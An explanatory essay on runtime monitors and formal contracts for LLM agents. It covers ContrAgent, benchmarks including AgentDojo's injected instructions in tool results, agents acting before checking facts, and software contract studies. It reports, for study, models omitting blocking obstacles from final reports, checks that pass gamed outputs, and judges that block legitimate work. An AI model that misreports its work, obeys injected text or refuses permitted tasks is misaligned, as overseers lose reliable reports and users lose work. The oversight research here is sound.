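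Agent sessions end, and if every run is finite, the monitor can enforce any rule that a program can evaluate and that an empty run satisfies. In theory, this removes Schneider's limit for agents.

In practice, the monitor often can't hold back an action and fake its result. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor would have to fake sending an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to "undo" the email, but no reply will come unless the email is really sent. Agents are especially dependent on real results because the model chooses each step after reading what the previous one returned. A monitor could hold the deletion of old records in a database transaction until the agent has copied them, but it probably couldn't hold back a refund that the agent has to confirm with the customer's bank.

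### Contracts as automata

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a monitor for agents built on these ideas. ContrAgent uses a fixed list of predicates over tool calls, their arguments and their results. `Call(refund)` is true when the agent calls the refund tool, `Num(refund, amount) ≤ 42` is true when the amount is at most $42, and `OutHas(T, p)` is true when the result of tool T matches the pattern p. Other predicates count calls or check permissions. The monitor evaluates all of them without a language model.

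Temporal operators combine the predicates into rules about a whole trace. G means "always", F "eventually", X "at the agent's next action" and U "until". Because the traces are finite, "eventually" means before the session ends. The rule that the agent must check the policy before any refund becomes:

(¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund

Either there is no refund until a check has happened, or there is never a refund.

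A contract in ContrAgent has an assumption and a guarantee. The assumption concerns things the agent doesn't control, such as tool results, permissions and user input. For example, the assumption might be that the policy service returns valid authorisation data, and the guarantee that the agent refunds only the authorised amount. The agent satisfies the contract if the assumption implies the guarantee, so it has no obligation when the assumption is false, much as the supplier has none in Meyer's scheme when the precondition is false.

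ContrAgent translates each formula into a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of states and a fixed rule for moving between them based on which predicates are true at the current step. The trace satisfies the formula if the machine ends in an accepting state. The machine doesn't keep running totals. Instead, the monitor checks whether a comparison like "at most two transfers" is true and passes the machine only the result.

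While the session is running, each contract has one of three verdicts:

- **IDLE:** The assumption has failed permanently, so the contract no longer applies.
- **FAIL:** The guarantee has failed permanently, and the assumption has not.
- **ACTIVE:** Neither has failed permanently.

Suppose a contract requires approval before any refund and caps refunds at $42. The agent has obtained approval and proposes a refund of $50. No later action could make this acceptable, so the verdict is FAIL, and the monitor blocks the call before the refund goes through.

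"Every refund request is eventually answered" works differently. As a formula it is G(request → F answer), and its automaton needs two states, "clear" and "pending". A request moves it from clear to pending, and an answer moves it back. Only "clear" is an accepting state. If the contract has no assumption, a short session might go like this:

| Step | Agent's action | State | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
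| 1 | Looks up Ana's order | Clear | ACTIVE |
| 2 | Logs Ana's refund request | Pending | ACTIVE |
| 3 | Checks the refund policy | Pending | ACTIVE |
| 4 | Sends Ana a decision | Clear | ACTIVE |
| 5 | Logs Ben's refund request | Pending | ACTIVE |
| End | Session closes | Pending | FAIL |

The verdict is ACTIVE at every step, even while a customer is waiting, because the agent could still answer. The monitor has no action to block. ContrAgent therefore makes an extra check at the end of the session, as Soteria does at the end of a task. ContrAgent sends the agent a message about each outstanding obligation, and the verdict becomes FAIL if the agent still doesn't act. The message gives the agent another chance to answer but can't force it to.

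The formula also accepts sessions that the English sentence rules out. If Ana and Ben had both made requests before step 4, the decision sent to Ana would have returned the automaton to "clear", and the session would have passed with Ben still waiting. To prevent this, the contract has to match each decision to its own request, as Soteria's airline formula does with reservation numbers.

An operator could instead use the stricter rule G(request → X answer), which requires the answer to be the agent's next action. ContrAgent can enforce this as the session runs by rejecting anything else, but this would block step 3, where the agent checks the refund policy before deciding.

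### ContrAgent's results

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on four benchmarks, only one of which involved controlling live agents. This was SOPBench, where an agent has to follow written procedures in seven areas of customer service, such as banking and healthcare. Success is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks in which the forbidden action didn't happen. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent and 40 tasks per area, the averages were:

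| Condition | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The prompt and the second model both achieved safety by blocking a lot of legitimate work, while ContrAgent blocked very little. The difference grew with the number of constraints. On tasks with ten or more, success fell to 18% with the procedure in the prompt but was 100% with ContrAgent. When Xiao and colleagues switched to a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, safety with the prompt fell from 94% to 45%, while safety with ContrAgent remained at 98%.

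ContrAgent did less well on recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models. It rarely flagged a safe run, with a false alarm rate below 1% for 19 of the models, but it caught only 75.1% of 5,435 unsafe runs. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it caught 54.7% of 95 unsafe runs. Correcting the most influential predicate by hand raised the overall figure only to 75.4%, so misread tool calls were not the cause. Xiao and colleagues attribute the remaining misses to rules that the library of contracts lacks. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the contracts did so much better in the live test, where they must have stopped about 97% of the violations that would otherwise have occurred to raise safety from 32% to 98%. The library may have happened to cover the live tasks well.

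The second benchmark, AgentDojo, hides an attacker's instructions in emails, calendar entries and other tool results. ContrAgent treated a value as untrusted if it came from a tool result and the user hadn't mentioned it. It blocked any action aimed at an untrusted value unless that value was in a set of legitimate targets for the task. On recorded runs from 22 models, this would have cut the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. For GPT-4o, the share would have fallen from 47.7% to 11.1%, and the agent would still have completed 71.8% of the harmless tasks, compared with 72.6% without ContrAgent. But the legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's own reference solutions, which a company deploying an agent wouldn't have. A version with rules derived from the attacks reached 1.7% across all models, but Xiao and colleagues tested it on those same attacks.

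The third, R-Judge, tests whether a checker can recognise unsafe behaviour in 571 recorded conversations, 301 of them unsafe. When ContrAgent flagged a conversation, it was right 97.0% of the time, and it found 87.0% of the unsafe ones. Its F1 score, which combines those two figures, was 91.8%, compared with about 89% for people and 74.4% for GPT-4o. AgentAuditor, which uses a language model with a memory of earlier cases, did better.

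On τ²-bench, customer-service agents normally pass if the database ends up in the right state. Xiao and colleagues also required that the agent break none of 37 policy rules. Claude 3.7 passed all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain, but it never did so without breaking a rule. This is mostly due to a single rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn, which Claude 3.7 broke in 97% to 99% of its successful runs. Without that rule, its scores were 59%, 26% and 19%, compared with 60%, 36% and 25% for outcomes alone. A count of violations depends heavily on which rules are easy to test. The 37 rules are those a program can check from tool names, arguments and the order of calls, and Xiao and colleagues left out rules that need facts from the database.

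### What the trace leaves out

Even a rule about tool calls can miss some of the actions it is meant to cover. One of Schneider's automata forbids sending messages after reading a file, but it works only if the predicate "send" is true for every way of sending a message, and some of these may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". Giving an agent access to a shell makes this problem much worse. A rule triggered by the tool `delete_records` does nothing if the agent deletes the same records with a database command run in the shell.

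An automaton can check that approval came before a refund, because this concerns only the order of two tool calls. Other requirements do not correspond to any tool call. Whether the customer was misled depends on what the agent wrote, what was true, and what the customer understood. ContrAgent can search the agent's messages for a pattern, which would catch a forbidden phrase but not a false reassurance. Xiao and colleagues accept that such harms need a separate check on content. Of the AgentDojo attacks their method missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call, and some of these succeeded entirely within the agent's written reply.

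For many conditions, the designer of a checker can choose what it reads. If the subgoal is to archive 1,200 records, the checker could read the agent's final message, the status returned by the archive tool, or the archive itself. The message is the easiest to get and the least reliable. The status is more reliable, but a job can finish without copying every record. Even if the archive contains 1,200 records, they may not be the right ones.

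Test results from recent models are one reason not to rely on an agent's final message. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that these models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. A checker that reads only the final message can miss them, because every sentence in the message may be true.

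The trace would often still contain the evidence, because trying to open the missing file returns an error. A contract could require that the agent's report eventually mention the file after such an error. That is another liveness property, so the monitor could settle it only when the session ends. Somebody would also have to think of the rule beforehand.

### Acting before the facts are established

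An agent can also reach the right result without good grounds for its action. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses SafeActBench, a benchmark of 656 cases in areas such as customer service, healthcare and finance, to measure how often this happens. In one example, an agent has to refund a duplicate charge, C2. It should first confirm that C2 is a duplicate, that it is eligible for a refund, and that the amount is right. If the agent looks up a different charge, C1, and finds the same amount, $49.99, it has established nothing about C2, even if the refund turns out to be correct.

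For an action a, let R(a) be the set of facts that the agent must establish first. Then:

Supported(a) ⇔ every r in R(a) is established before a

A program records each fact the agent has obtained, where it came from and what it refers to, and tests this condition without a language model. People who reviewed 300 of its decisions disagreed with 5.

In 131 of the cases, the agent should investigate and then take exactly one action. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent's first attempt to act came too early, counting only runs in which it tried to act. Lin and colleagues ran each model both in its associated agent software, such as Claude Code or Codex, and in a shared program, Inspect.

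| Model | Associated software | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.8% | 43.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.8% | 50.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.9% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 37.3% | 37.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.9% | 46.3% |

These rates are high for models released in 2026, though acting early didn't necessarily cause harm, since the unchecked facts may well have been true. The agents rarely had trouble with the action itself. When they finished investigating first, they completed the case correctly 93% to 100% of the time in nine of the ten combinations, and 83% of the time in the other.

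Lin and colleagues also removed one decisive record from 43 of these cases and ran three of the models again. The agents acted less often, but still did so in about half of the runs. In 65 of the 66 runs where they acted, the agent had called the tool that should have returned the missing record, although not necessarily before acting. A contract that only requires the agent to call the lookup tool before the refund could therefore pass runs in which the lookup found nothing. The predicate has to test what the lookup returned and which charge it was for.

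Oddly, the agents were more careful when the requester assured them that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. DeepSeek's model acted in 6 of the 43 cases with this assurance, compared with 23 without it. These models seem to treat an unsupported claim as a stronger reason not to act than a gap in the evidence.

In Alpern and Schneider's terms, "no action before its supporting facts" is a safety property. A violation can be detected when the agent attempts the action, so a monitor that can only block calls could enforce the property, provided somebody has written down the supporting facts R(a) for every action the agent might take. Lin and colleagues knew each task in advance, but a correct run still needed an average of 5.6 to 7.1 specific lookups, depending on the type of task, and a second researcher reviewed the requirements for each case. Two annotators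 then checked 813 of these requirements and disagreed about whether the fact was necessary in about one in fifteen.

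## The work of writing specifications

Before a monitor can block an unsupported refund, somebody has to write down which facts a refund needs. It is too early to know how much of this work companies will do for their agents. But the use of contracts in ordinary code is well documented. Programmers who could attach them wrote some, and kept them short and simple.

### How much programmers write

In *Contracts in Practice*, Estler, Furia and colleagues (2012) followed 21 open-source projects, eight in Eiffel, seven in C# and six in Java, through more than 7,700 revisions. The projects' latest versions total about 830,000 lines, and all the revisions together total more than 260 million.

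In 14 of the 21 projects, at least 35% of the public routines (those that outside code can call) typically had a precondition, a postcondition or both. In seven projects, at least half did. The share ranged from 2% in an editor for Java bytecode to 90% in a small Eiffel library. Dafny, the verifier that Soteria uses, was one of the projects, at 64%.

These projects are far from typical. Estler and colleagues accepted only projects with at least 30 revisions and with contracts on at least 5% of their elements. Of 44 projects that officially used JML, a contract notation for Java, only six met both requirements. Several of the 21 were tools for checking programs, whose programmers presumably favor contracts, and one came from the researchers' own group. As a partial check, the researchers repeated the analysis on ten projects by students, most of whom were new to Eiffel, and found several of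 the same trends. Still, the percentages are best read as what programmers who are willing to write contracts can keep up over years.

*Are Practitioners Writing Contracts?* (Chalin, 2006) had used a larger and less selective sample of 85 Eiffel projects, with 7.9 million lines of code, over half of them from five proprietary projects. Assertions made up 5.0% of the code, ranging from 4.2% in the proprietary projects to 6.7% in the libraries and samples supplied with EiffelStudio, a development environment for the language. Hoare had estimated 1% for Microsoft Office. But 52.4% of the Eiffel classes contained no assertions, though some of these would have inherited contracts from other classes.

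Meyer, who co-wrote the study of the 21 projects, was more optimistic. In *New article*, Meyer (2014) argued that where a language supports contracts, programmers "apply them as a matter of course". By Chalin's count, they did so in about half the classes written in a language designed for contracts.

Assertions are rarer in languages without that support. *Assert Use in GitHub Projects* (Casalnuovo, Devanbu and colleagues, 2015) started with the 100 most popular C and C++ projects on GitHub and dropped 31 to which developers had added fewer than ten assertions. In the remaining 69, which included Linux, 4.6% of routines contained an assertion (10.7% in C++ and 2% in C). Most of the routines with assertions still didn't have contracts in Meyer's sense, since a single test anywhere in the routine was enough to count.

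### Which conditions they write

Preconditions are easier to write than postconditions, but two studies found that they were not much more common. In Chalin's sample, 50% of assertion lines were in preconditions and 40% in postconditions. Estler and colleagues found the two about equally common, though preconditions had more clauses (separate conditions joined by "and") in all but three of their projects. In Dafny, for instance, a precondition typically had 2.3 clauses and a postcondition 1.0.

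One reason may be that some routines work on any input and so need no precondition. Every routine needs a postcondition, because without one any result is allowed. But a strong postcondition takes more effort to write, since it often has to relate the result to the starting state. Programmers seem to settle for weaker ones, even though stronger postconditions catch more errors.

The most common condition by far was that a reference is not null, meaning roughly that the object a routine is about to use exists. Such checks appeared in 35% of Chalin's assertion lines, and in 80% to 96% of the preconditions in the C# projects that Estler and colleagues studied. The keyword `old`, which compares the result with the starting state, appeared in up to 39% of postconditions in some Eiffel projects, but in at most 3% in Java and practically none in C#. Quantifiers ("for every" and "there exists") hardly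 ever appeared in preconditions or postconditions in any of the three languages.

A good contract for the database deletion needs all of these rare features. "Every record that has left the live table has an identical copy in the archive" contains a "for every", a "there exists" and a comparison with the old state. Soteria's formula for cancelling a reservation also begins with "for every" cancellation and "there exists" an earlier check. Dietrich, Pearce and colleagues, who studied contracts in Java programs in 2017, thought ordinary programmers were unlikely to adopt techniques with heavy formalism and specialised syntax. A language model can now draft the formula, which removes part of the obstacle, but whoever approves the draft must still be able to read it.

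Chalin's paper includes an example of a programmer giving up partway through a specification. A library routine takes a list of true-or-false values and computes their "exclusive or". Its postcondition gives the correct result for lists of length zero, one and two. For longer lists it has only an English comment, beginning "there exists one and only one", which the program can't test. Chalin counted almost 14,000 lines of such comments, about 70% of them in postconditions. Chalin suggests that either the condition was too complex to express or the programmer expected the test to run too slowly.

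### How long contracts last

Contracts seem to need little upkeep once written. For each project, Estler and colleagues counted the revisions in which programmers changed a routine's code together with its contract, and those in which they changed only the code. Changing only the code was more common in all 21 projects. Excluding routines that had no contract to change made the difference smaller, but it was still statistically significant (p ≈ 0.005).

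This is probably because a contract describes what a routine is for, which changes less often than how it works. Contracts also can't fall far behind the code if programmers run them during testing, because an outdated contract fails and somebody has to fix it.

The share of routines with contracts stayed fairly steady too. In three projects, including Dafny, it fell as the project grew, and Estler and colleagues wonder whether this is "specification fatigue". They think the effect is small, if it exists, and that mergers of separately developed code explain part of the fall.

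Casalnuovo and colleagues found that developers later changed or deleted 64.59% of the assertions they had added, which appears to suggest the opposite but is not a flat contradiction. Their study followed assertions in GitHub projects through histories of up to 23 years, and even a condition that changes rarely may change eventually. An assertion inside a C function may also concern a local detail that disappears when a developer rewrites the function, whereas a contract concerns what callers can rely on, so conditions at the boundary between components probably last longer.

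### Assertions and faults

There is only weak evidence that assertions reduce the number of faults, which makes the work of writing them harder to justify. In 2006, Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Ball compared the files of two Microsoft projects. According to a summary by Casalnuovo and colleagues, files with a higher density of assertions had a slightly lower density of faults.

Casalnuovo and colleagues then tested this on about 909,000 methods and similar units of code. They counted a defect whenever the description of a change to the method contained a word like "bug" or "fix", and they controlled for the amount of code added and the number of developers. Methods with assertions were a little less likely to have had a defect. Assertions after the first made almost no difference, except in methods that many developers had worked on. The number of developers explained roughly a hundred times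 as much of the variation in defects as assertions did. Kochhar and Lo repeated the study in *Revisiting assert use in GitHub projects* (2017) and also found a small but statistically significant relationship.

Part of this relationship may be due to who writes assertions. In both GitHub studies, developers who added assertions to a method tended to know it better and to have made a larger share of its changes than those who didn't. They might well introduce fewer bugs even without assertions. Nobody has worked on an agent's newly invented subgoal before, so there is no developer with similar experience to write its assertions.

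Programmers also often add assertions after a failure. Casalnuovo and colleagues read 96 changes to Linux and the database MySQL that were labelled as bug fixes and added assertions. They could connect the assertion to the fix in 48 of them. In one, MySQL had been reading past the end of a block of memory, so the programmer made the block larger and added an assertion that it was large enough. The right condition is much easier to write when a recent failure shows what to forbid.

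### Contracts around calls to a language model

The best recent evidence about agents comes from *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, October 2026). The study covers 40 popular open-source agent programs, including Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, which total 13.4 million lines of code. The researchers found 496 call sites, places where a program builds a request, sends it to a language model and acts on the reply.

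Suppose a postcondition requires a language model's reply to name one of five available tools. The surrounding program has to check the reply to enforce this, because a model can't guarantee what it returns the way an ordinary routine's code can.

Reading the code shows which checks exist but not which ones are missing. Weng and colleagues therefore needed a standard that didn't come from the code, and built one with four AI agents working separately:

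1. One agent reads the code and describes what the call is meant to achieve, leaving out how the program checks anything.
2. Another sees only this description and derives an expected contract. For each condition it must give a concrete failure that could happen without it. The condition must not reject legitimate replies or repeat another condition.
3. Another sees only the code and lists the conditions that the program actually imposes.
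4. The last compares the two lists.

Three of the researchers reviewed the output of every step, in full or on a sample, and made 17,428 judgments in the process.

They also graded each condition by how strongly the program enforces it. In the database example, the three levels of assurance for "never delete a record that has no copy" would be:

- **Prompt-only:** The prompt tells the model not to do it, and nothing checks whether the model complies.
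- **Code-checked:** The program looks for the copy before it carries out a deletion.
- **Capability-bound:** The model has no means of deleting such a record, for instance because its database account lacks permission.

A prompt-only condition fails whenever the model makes a mistake or follows an attacker's text. A code-checked condition fails only if the check has a bug, and a capability-bound one shouldn't fail at all.

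The programs imposed 5,017 conditions, 78% of which were code-checked or capability-bound, and 82% of call sites had code checks both before and after the call. Despite these checks, the programs failed to meet 63% of the 2,699 expected conditions. Usually, a check existed but covered only some cases. For example, SWE-agent, a coding agent, limits the model to one action per reply but enforces this for only one of the reply formats. Another 15% of expected conditions had no counterpart in the code. Postconditions were unmet most often, at 72%.

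Only 26 of 492 call sites, or 5.3%, met their whole expected contract. This is largely the same finding as the 63%, but it looks worse because a call site had to meet every condition to count. If a contract had four conditions and the program met each with probability 37%, independently of the others, it would meet all four about 2% of the time. The median call site met a third of its contract.

The conditions developers wrote resemble those in the older studies. After a call, the programs mostly extracted and tidied the reply (557 conditions) or handled errors (479). They much less often compared a value with a list or range of permitted ones (114). Another 268 conditions about the form of the reply appeared only in prompts, although code could have tested them. In TradingAgents, a financial trading program, the prompt limits the model to eight market indicators, but the code never counts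 them. Developers were not much more careful where the stakes were higher. Where the reply could determine what the program did next, 61% of expected conditions were unmet, compared with 66% elsewhere.

It is harder to say how much these gaps matter, because an expected contract is a judgment about what a program should check, and another team might have judged somewhat differently. To see which gaps had consequences, Weng and colleagues traced all 1,697 by hand. They judged that 290 were on a path that could lead to harm, and that the missing condition would have stopped or limited the harm in 114 of these. The 114 gaps came from 60 underlying faults, 38 of which occurred in runtime tests. Small patches stopped the original failure in all 38 cases and completely closed 23 of them.

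In 15 of the 22 cases that did not occur, the model or the service running it refused to produce the harmful value. This offers some protection, but the developer could lose it by switching models. The tests replaced every program's usual model with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Only about 7% of the gaps had a demonstrated route to harm that the missing condition would have affected, which gives some hope that a short specification could be enough. But finding that 7% required a detailed contract for every call site and then a great deal of manual tracing. As a shortcut, Weng and colleagues suggest starting from what the program does with a reply. The nine most severe faults were all in places where the reply steered the program, became part of its data or ran as code.

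### Writing once, checking many times

The effort is easier to justify if many tasks share a specification. Soteria's three sets of tasks give some idea of how far this goes:

| Tasks | Formulas | Number of tasks | Tasks per formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 24 | 50 | 2.1 |
| Online shop | 33 | 114 | 3.5 |
| Toolathlon | 41 | 43 | 1.0 |

Each set took a few hours, most of which he and his colleagues spent reading the policy and checking the model's drafts. They also went through the policy clause by clause to make sure they had a formula for every rule about changing data whose violation could be detected from the tool calls.

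If "a few hours" means four, the 98 formulas took about 12 hours, or a little over seven minutes each. A formula that takes W minutes to write and applies to n tasks requires W/n minutes of writing per task. For an airline that handles 10,000 requests under the same policy, four hours of writing comes to about 1.4 seconds per request. A new predicate for a subgoal that occurs only once takes the full seven minutes. If an agent sets itself 20 subgoals in a session, writing predicates for them would take well over two hours. The true figure is probably higher, because He and colleagues had a written policy to work from, and a new subgoal usually comes without one.

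In the Toolathlon row, where tasks are more varied, there were almost as many formulas as tasks. Most of the formulas concern tools rather than the purpose of any task. One requires the agent to look up a table's structure before inserting or updating data, and another to read a file or list its folder before writing or deleting. Because rules like these apply to almost any job that uses the tool, they can't test whether the agent did a particular job correctly.

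Reuse also gives people more chances to find mistakes in the specification. If an error in a formula affects 5% of the tasks the formula applies to, the probability that at least one of n tasks is affected is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 5% for one task and 92% for 50. He and colleagues, for example, made their corrections during the audit, after the clause-by-clause check. A predicate for a one-off subgoal gets no such second review before it is used.

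However, an affected task helps correct a shared formula only if somebody notices the error. A customer will probably complain if the formula wrongly blocks a cancellation, but perhaps nobody will if it wrongly allows one. The formula also repeats its error on every task it affects until someone corrects it.

On balance, the argument clearly favours contracts on tools and standard procedures. An agent may have a few dozen tools and use them in thousands of tasks. A tool's purpose should also change slowly, as the contracts did in the projects that Estler and colleagues studied. Subgoals are more like the code inside a routine, which programmers rewrote much more often. Weng and colleagues would extend this reuse by putting some checks into the frameworks used to build agents. For instance, a framework could reject any tool name that the developer hasn't declared, and every agent built on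 it would have that check.

### Subgoals that nobody anticipated

Contracts on tools give some protection even when an agent adopts a new subgoal, because the agent still has to act through those tools. Suppose the agent decides to remove customers who have moved abroad instead of archiving old records. A contract on the deletion tool can still require the agent to copy each record first, but it can't check whether these were the right customers to remove.

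The gap between what a contract checks and what the subgoal requires is widest when success depends on something nobody has defined. Suppose the agent sets itself the subgoal "merge duplicate customer records". A contract on the merging tool can require that both records exist and that there is a backup, but the hard part is deciding what counts as a duplicate. Two customers called J. Smith at the same address may be one person who registered twice, or a father and son.

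An agent may also use a familiar tool for an unfamiliar purpose. GPT-5.4-mini did this with its business-class upgrade, which the people writing the airline formulas had apparently not anticipated. General-purpose tools such as a shell are even harder to write contracts for, because a contract that covers every possible command can require very little without blocking a lot of legitimate work.

An operator could respond by forbidding any action that has no contract. Soteria has a similar strict mode, which allows the agent only the calls that its verified plan permits at that point. In an example from He and colleagues, a customer wants to cancel one reservation and look up another. If the plan covers only the cancellation, strict mode blocks the lookup, even though the lookup changes nothing and breaks no rule. The usual mode allows it. Strict mode therefore makes the most sense for narrow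 jobs where mistakes are serious. For other jobs, it removes much of the reason for using an agent.

Better automatic proving won't close this gap by itself. AI systems now write many machine-checked proofs, so proving that a plan meets its contract should become easier. But in Soteria this step was already quick. Dafny had a limit of ten seconds for each stage of a plan, while people spent hours deciding whether the formulas meant the same thing as the policy. An agent could merge the customer records and correctly prove that no two remaining records share a name and address, even though the merge had removed the younger J. Smith's account.

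## Postconditions that leave something out

The merge that removed the younger J. Smith's account passed because its postcondition described only part of what the company wanted. Sorting is the standard small example. Suppose a routine has to sort numbers in ascending order, and its postcondition is that no number in the output is larger than the one after it. Given 3, 1, 2, the routine can satisfy this by returning 1, 2, 3, but also by returning an empty list, which has no numbers out of order.

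The missing clause is that the output must be a permutation of the input, meaning that it contains the same numbers, each the same number of times. Simpler clauses allow wrong outputs. If the output only has to be as long as the input, the routine can return 1, 1, 1 for any three numbers. If it must also contain the same distinct values, the routine can still turn 3, 1, 1 into 1, 3, 3.

Together, the order and permutation clauses allow exactly one output for any list of numbers. But they can allow several when the routine sorts customer records by surname, because two Smiths can come in either order. Often this doesn't matter, but if an earlier step sorted the records by first name, its author may expect Adam Smith to stay ahead of Zoe Smith, which the contract doesn't guarantee.

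A monitor can evaluate the incomplete postcondition correctly and still pass the empty list. This is a missed violation, in which a check passes incorrect work.

### Repairing the database contract

The postcondition for the database deletion is that no live record is older than seven years. An agent could satisfy it by deleting all 10,000 live records. The precondition, that the archive job has finished, doesn't prevent the permanent loss of 8,800 of them, because the job copied only the 1,200 old records.

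An obvious repair is to add that the other 8,800 records must still be in the live table, unchanged. This excludes the mass deletion, but the agent could now leave the old records where they are and give them new dates. No live record would be older than seven years, and the 8,800 would be untouched. The live table must therefore contain those 8,800 records and no others. If L is the set of live records at the start, O the old ones among them, and L′ the live table at the end, the condition is:

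L′ = L − O

The original postcondition is now redundant, since no record in L − O is old. But the checker needs L, which it can't reconstruct after the deletion, so it has to save a copy of the records, or at least a fingerprint of each one, before the agent starts. It should also fix the cutoff date then. Otherwise a record that turns seven at midnight could cause a false alarm.

The contract also has to require that every record in O be readable in the archive and identical to the original. Checking that the archive holds 1,200 records isn't enough, because the copies might lack the customers' addresses. The checker should retrieve the records the way staff would, since an encrypted archive is useless if nobody has the key.

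Finally, the agent should alter nothing else. For instance, it shouldn't overwrite last year's archive to make room for the new copies. The table below pairs each clause with an outcome that it excludes but that satisfies all the clauses in the rows above.

| What the agent did | Clause that excludes it |
|---|---|
| Left 40 old records in the live table | No live record is older than seven years |
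| Deleted all 10,000 live records | The other 8,800 records are still there, unchanged |
| Gave the old records new dates | The live table contains no other records |
| Archived the old records without addresses | All 1,200 are readable in the archive and identical to the originals |
| Overwrote last year's archive | Nothing else has changed |

### Frame conditions

"Nothing else has changed" is a frame condition, the part of a postcondition that covers what must stay the same. The name comes from early AI research. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, the problem was to describe an action's effects in logic without also listing a huge number of obvious non-effects. A person assumes that moving a chair doesn't change the color of the walls, but a logical description of the move doesn't imply this unless it includes a statement ruling out the change.

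Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter (1995) showed in *On the frame problem in procedure specifications* that contracts for programs have the same problem. A postcondition places no limits on anything it doesn't mention. If it requires only that a customer's record contain the new address, a routine can enter the address, empty the customer's account, and still pass.

Listing everything that stays the same is possible but tedious. Suppose a system has 40 tables and 25 routines that each change two tables. Every routine leaves 38 tables unchanged, so the contracts need 25 × 38 = 950 clauses just for the unchanged tables. Adding one more table means revising nearly all the contracts. Borgida and colleagues found that specifications of this kind become long, cumbersome and hard to change.

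Their solution adapts an idea from AI called explanation closure. For each part of the system, the programmer lists everything that could change it, instead of listing what each routine leaves alone. For example, if only the deletion and merging routines can remove a record from the live table, and neither has run, the record must still be there. This takes about one statement per table, and writing the statements also reminds the programmer of effects that the contracts have left out.

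*Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus* (Schubert, 1990) illustrates the reasoning with a room where only a man, a robot and a cat could act. To show that a piece of furniture is still the same colour, it is enough to know that only painting or dyeing could change it and that none of the three did either. But this works only if the lists of actors and actions are complete, and Schubert restricts the method to worlds with "fully specified actions".

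A postcondition can cover nearly everything that a small program with named variables might change, but it can't do the same for an agent that can send email and spend money. Suppose the customer database automatically sends a closing notice whenever a record leaves the live table. When the agent deletes the 1,200 old records, those customers are told that their accounts are closed, yet every clause about the tables and the archive is true. A checker could search the mail server's log if whoever wrote the contract thought of email, but the log won't show that a customer then opened an account with a competitor, which may happen days after the check has passed.

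Other people's actions cause the opposite problem, where the check fails even though the agent did nothing wrong. Staff and customers use the live table while the agent works, and if one of them corrects a phone number, the clause about the 8,800 unchanged records becomes false. The clause should be that the *agent* changed nothing else, but testing this requires a record of who made each change. Even that record may be misleading if the agent schedules a script to run overnight under another account.

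### How much weak postconditions miss

In *What Good Are Strong Specifications?*, Polikarpova, Furia, Meyer and colleagues (2012) measured the difference that stronger contracts make. They took 21 classes from EiffelBase, the standard Eiffel library of lists, trees and similar structures, and made a second version with the same code but much stronger postconditions and invariants. A testing tool then called the routines in both versions at random, about 87 million times in all, and recorded which checks failed.

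One of these routines, `merge_right`, inserts one list into another just after a marker called the cursor. Inserting o-n-e into b-a-r-t with the cursor on the "r" gives b-a-r-o-n-e-t. The original postcondition had two clauses, which required that the length of the result be the sum of the two original lengths and that the cursor not move.

Both clauses hold even if the routine inserts the letters in the wrong place, which is what happens when the cursor is before the first letter. Inserting u-n into f-o-l-d should then give u-n-f-o-l-d, but the routine produces f-u-n-o-l-d. The stronger postcondition describes the whole list:

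new list = old list up to the cursor + inserted list + rest of old list

When the cursor is at the start, the text before it is empty, so the result must begin with u-n, and the check fails.

The stronger contract also includes the line `modify sequence`, which lets the routine change only the elements of this list. A tool translates this line into ordinary clauses, such as one requiring that the cursor hasn't moved. This is practical because each class has a model, a short mathematical description of its state. A linked list's model is a sequence of elements and a cursor position, so there is very little besides the sequence to check. Polikarpova and colleagues call a contract complete if it allows only one final state of the model for each starting state. By this definition, the contract for sorting numbers is complete, but the one for sorting by surname isn't.

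Testing found 48 real faults with the original contracts and 103 with the strong ones. There were 110 different faults in total:

| Found with | Faults |
|---|---|
| Both sets of contracts | 41 |
| The original contracts only | 7 |
| The strong contracts only | 62 |

The library's developers confirmed 107 of the 110 as bugs. The original contracts therefore missed at least 56% of the faults, and more if there are others that neither set could detect. No amount of testing could have revealed any of the 62 without a stronger contract. Eleven of the faults violated clauses that the tool had generated from annotations such as `modify`. Eiffel programmers rarely write such clauses by hand.

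The weak contracts also led to the wrong routine being blamed. In a class for sets, which shouldn't contain duplicates, the routine `replace` could introduce one. The original invariant didn't exclude duplicates, so no check failed until `remove` deleted one copy and left the other. Under Meyer's rule, a failed postcondition is the fault of the routine that just ran, so `remove` was blamed even though it had worked correctly. There were 12 errors of this type with the original contracts and only one with the strong ones. The same could easily happen with subgoals if a bad copy from the archiving step was discovered only after the deletion.

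The strong contracts took about five person-weeks. The ratio of specification to code rose from 0.20 to 0.46, mostly because the postconditions became longer, while their number rose only from 985 clauses to 1,066. Polikarpova and colleagues estimate the return at about four faults per person-day, but this includes faults that the original contracts had already revealed. The 62 new faults alone amount to between two and three per day, which is still very good. The tool also ran about as many tests as before in the same time, though random tests mostly use small structures, which are quick to check.

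The people who wrote these contracts had also invented the method, so others might not do as well. In a smaller experiment, a bachelor's student learned the method in 8 hours, spent about 50 hours writing contracts for nine C# classes, and produced specifications of similar quality. Testing the classes against these specifications found nine faults.

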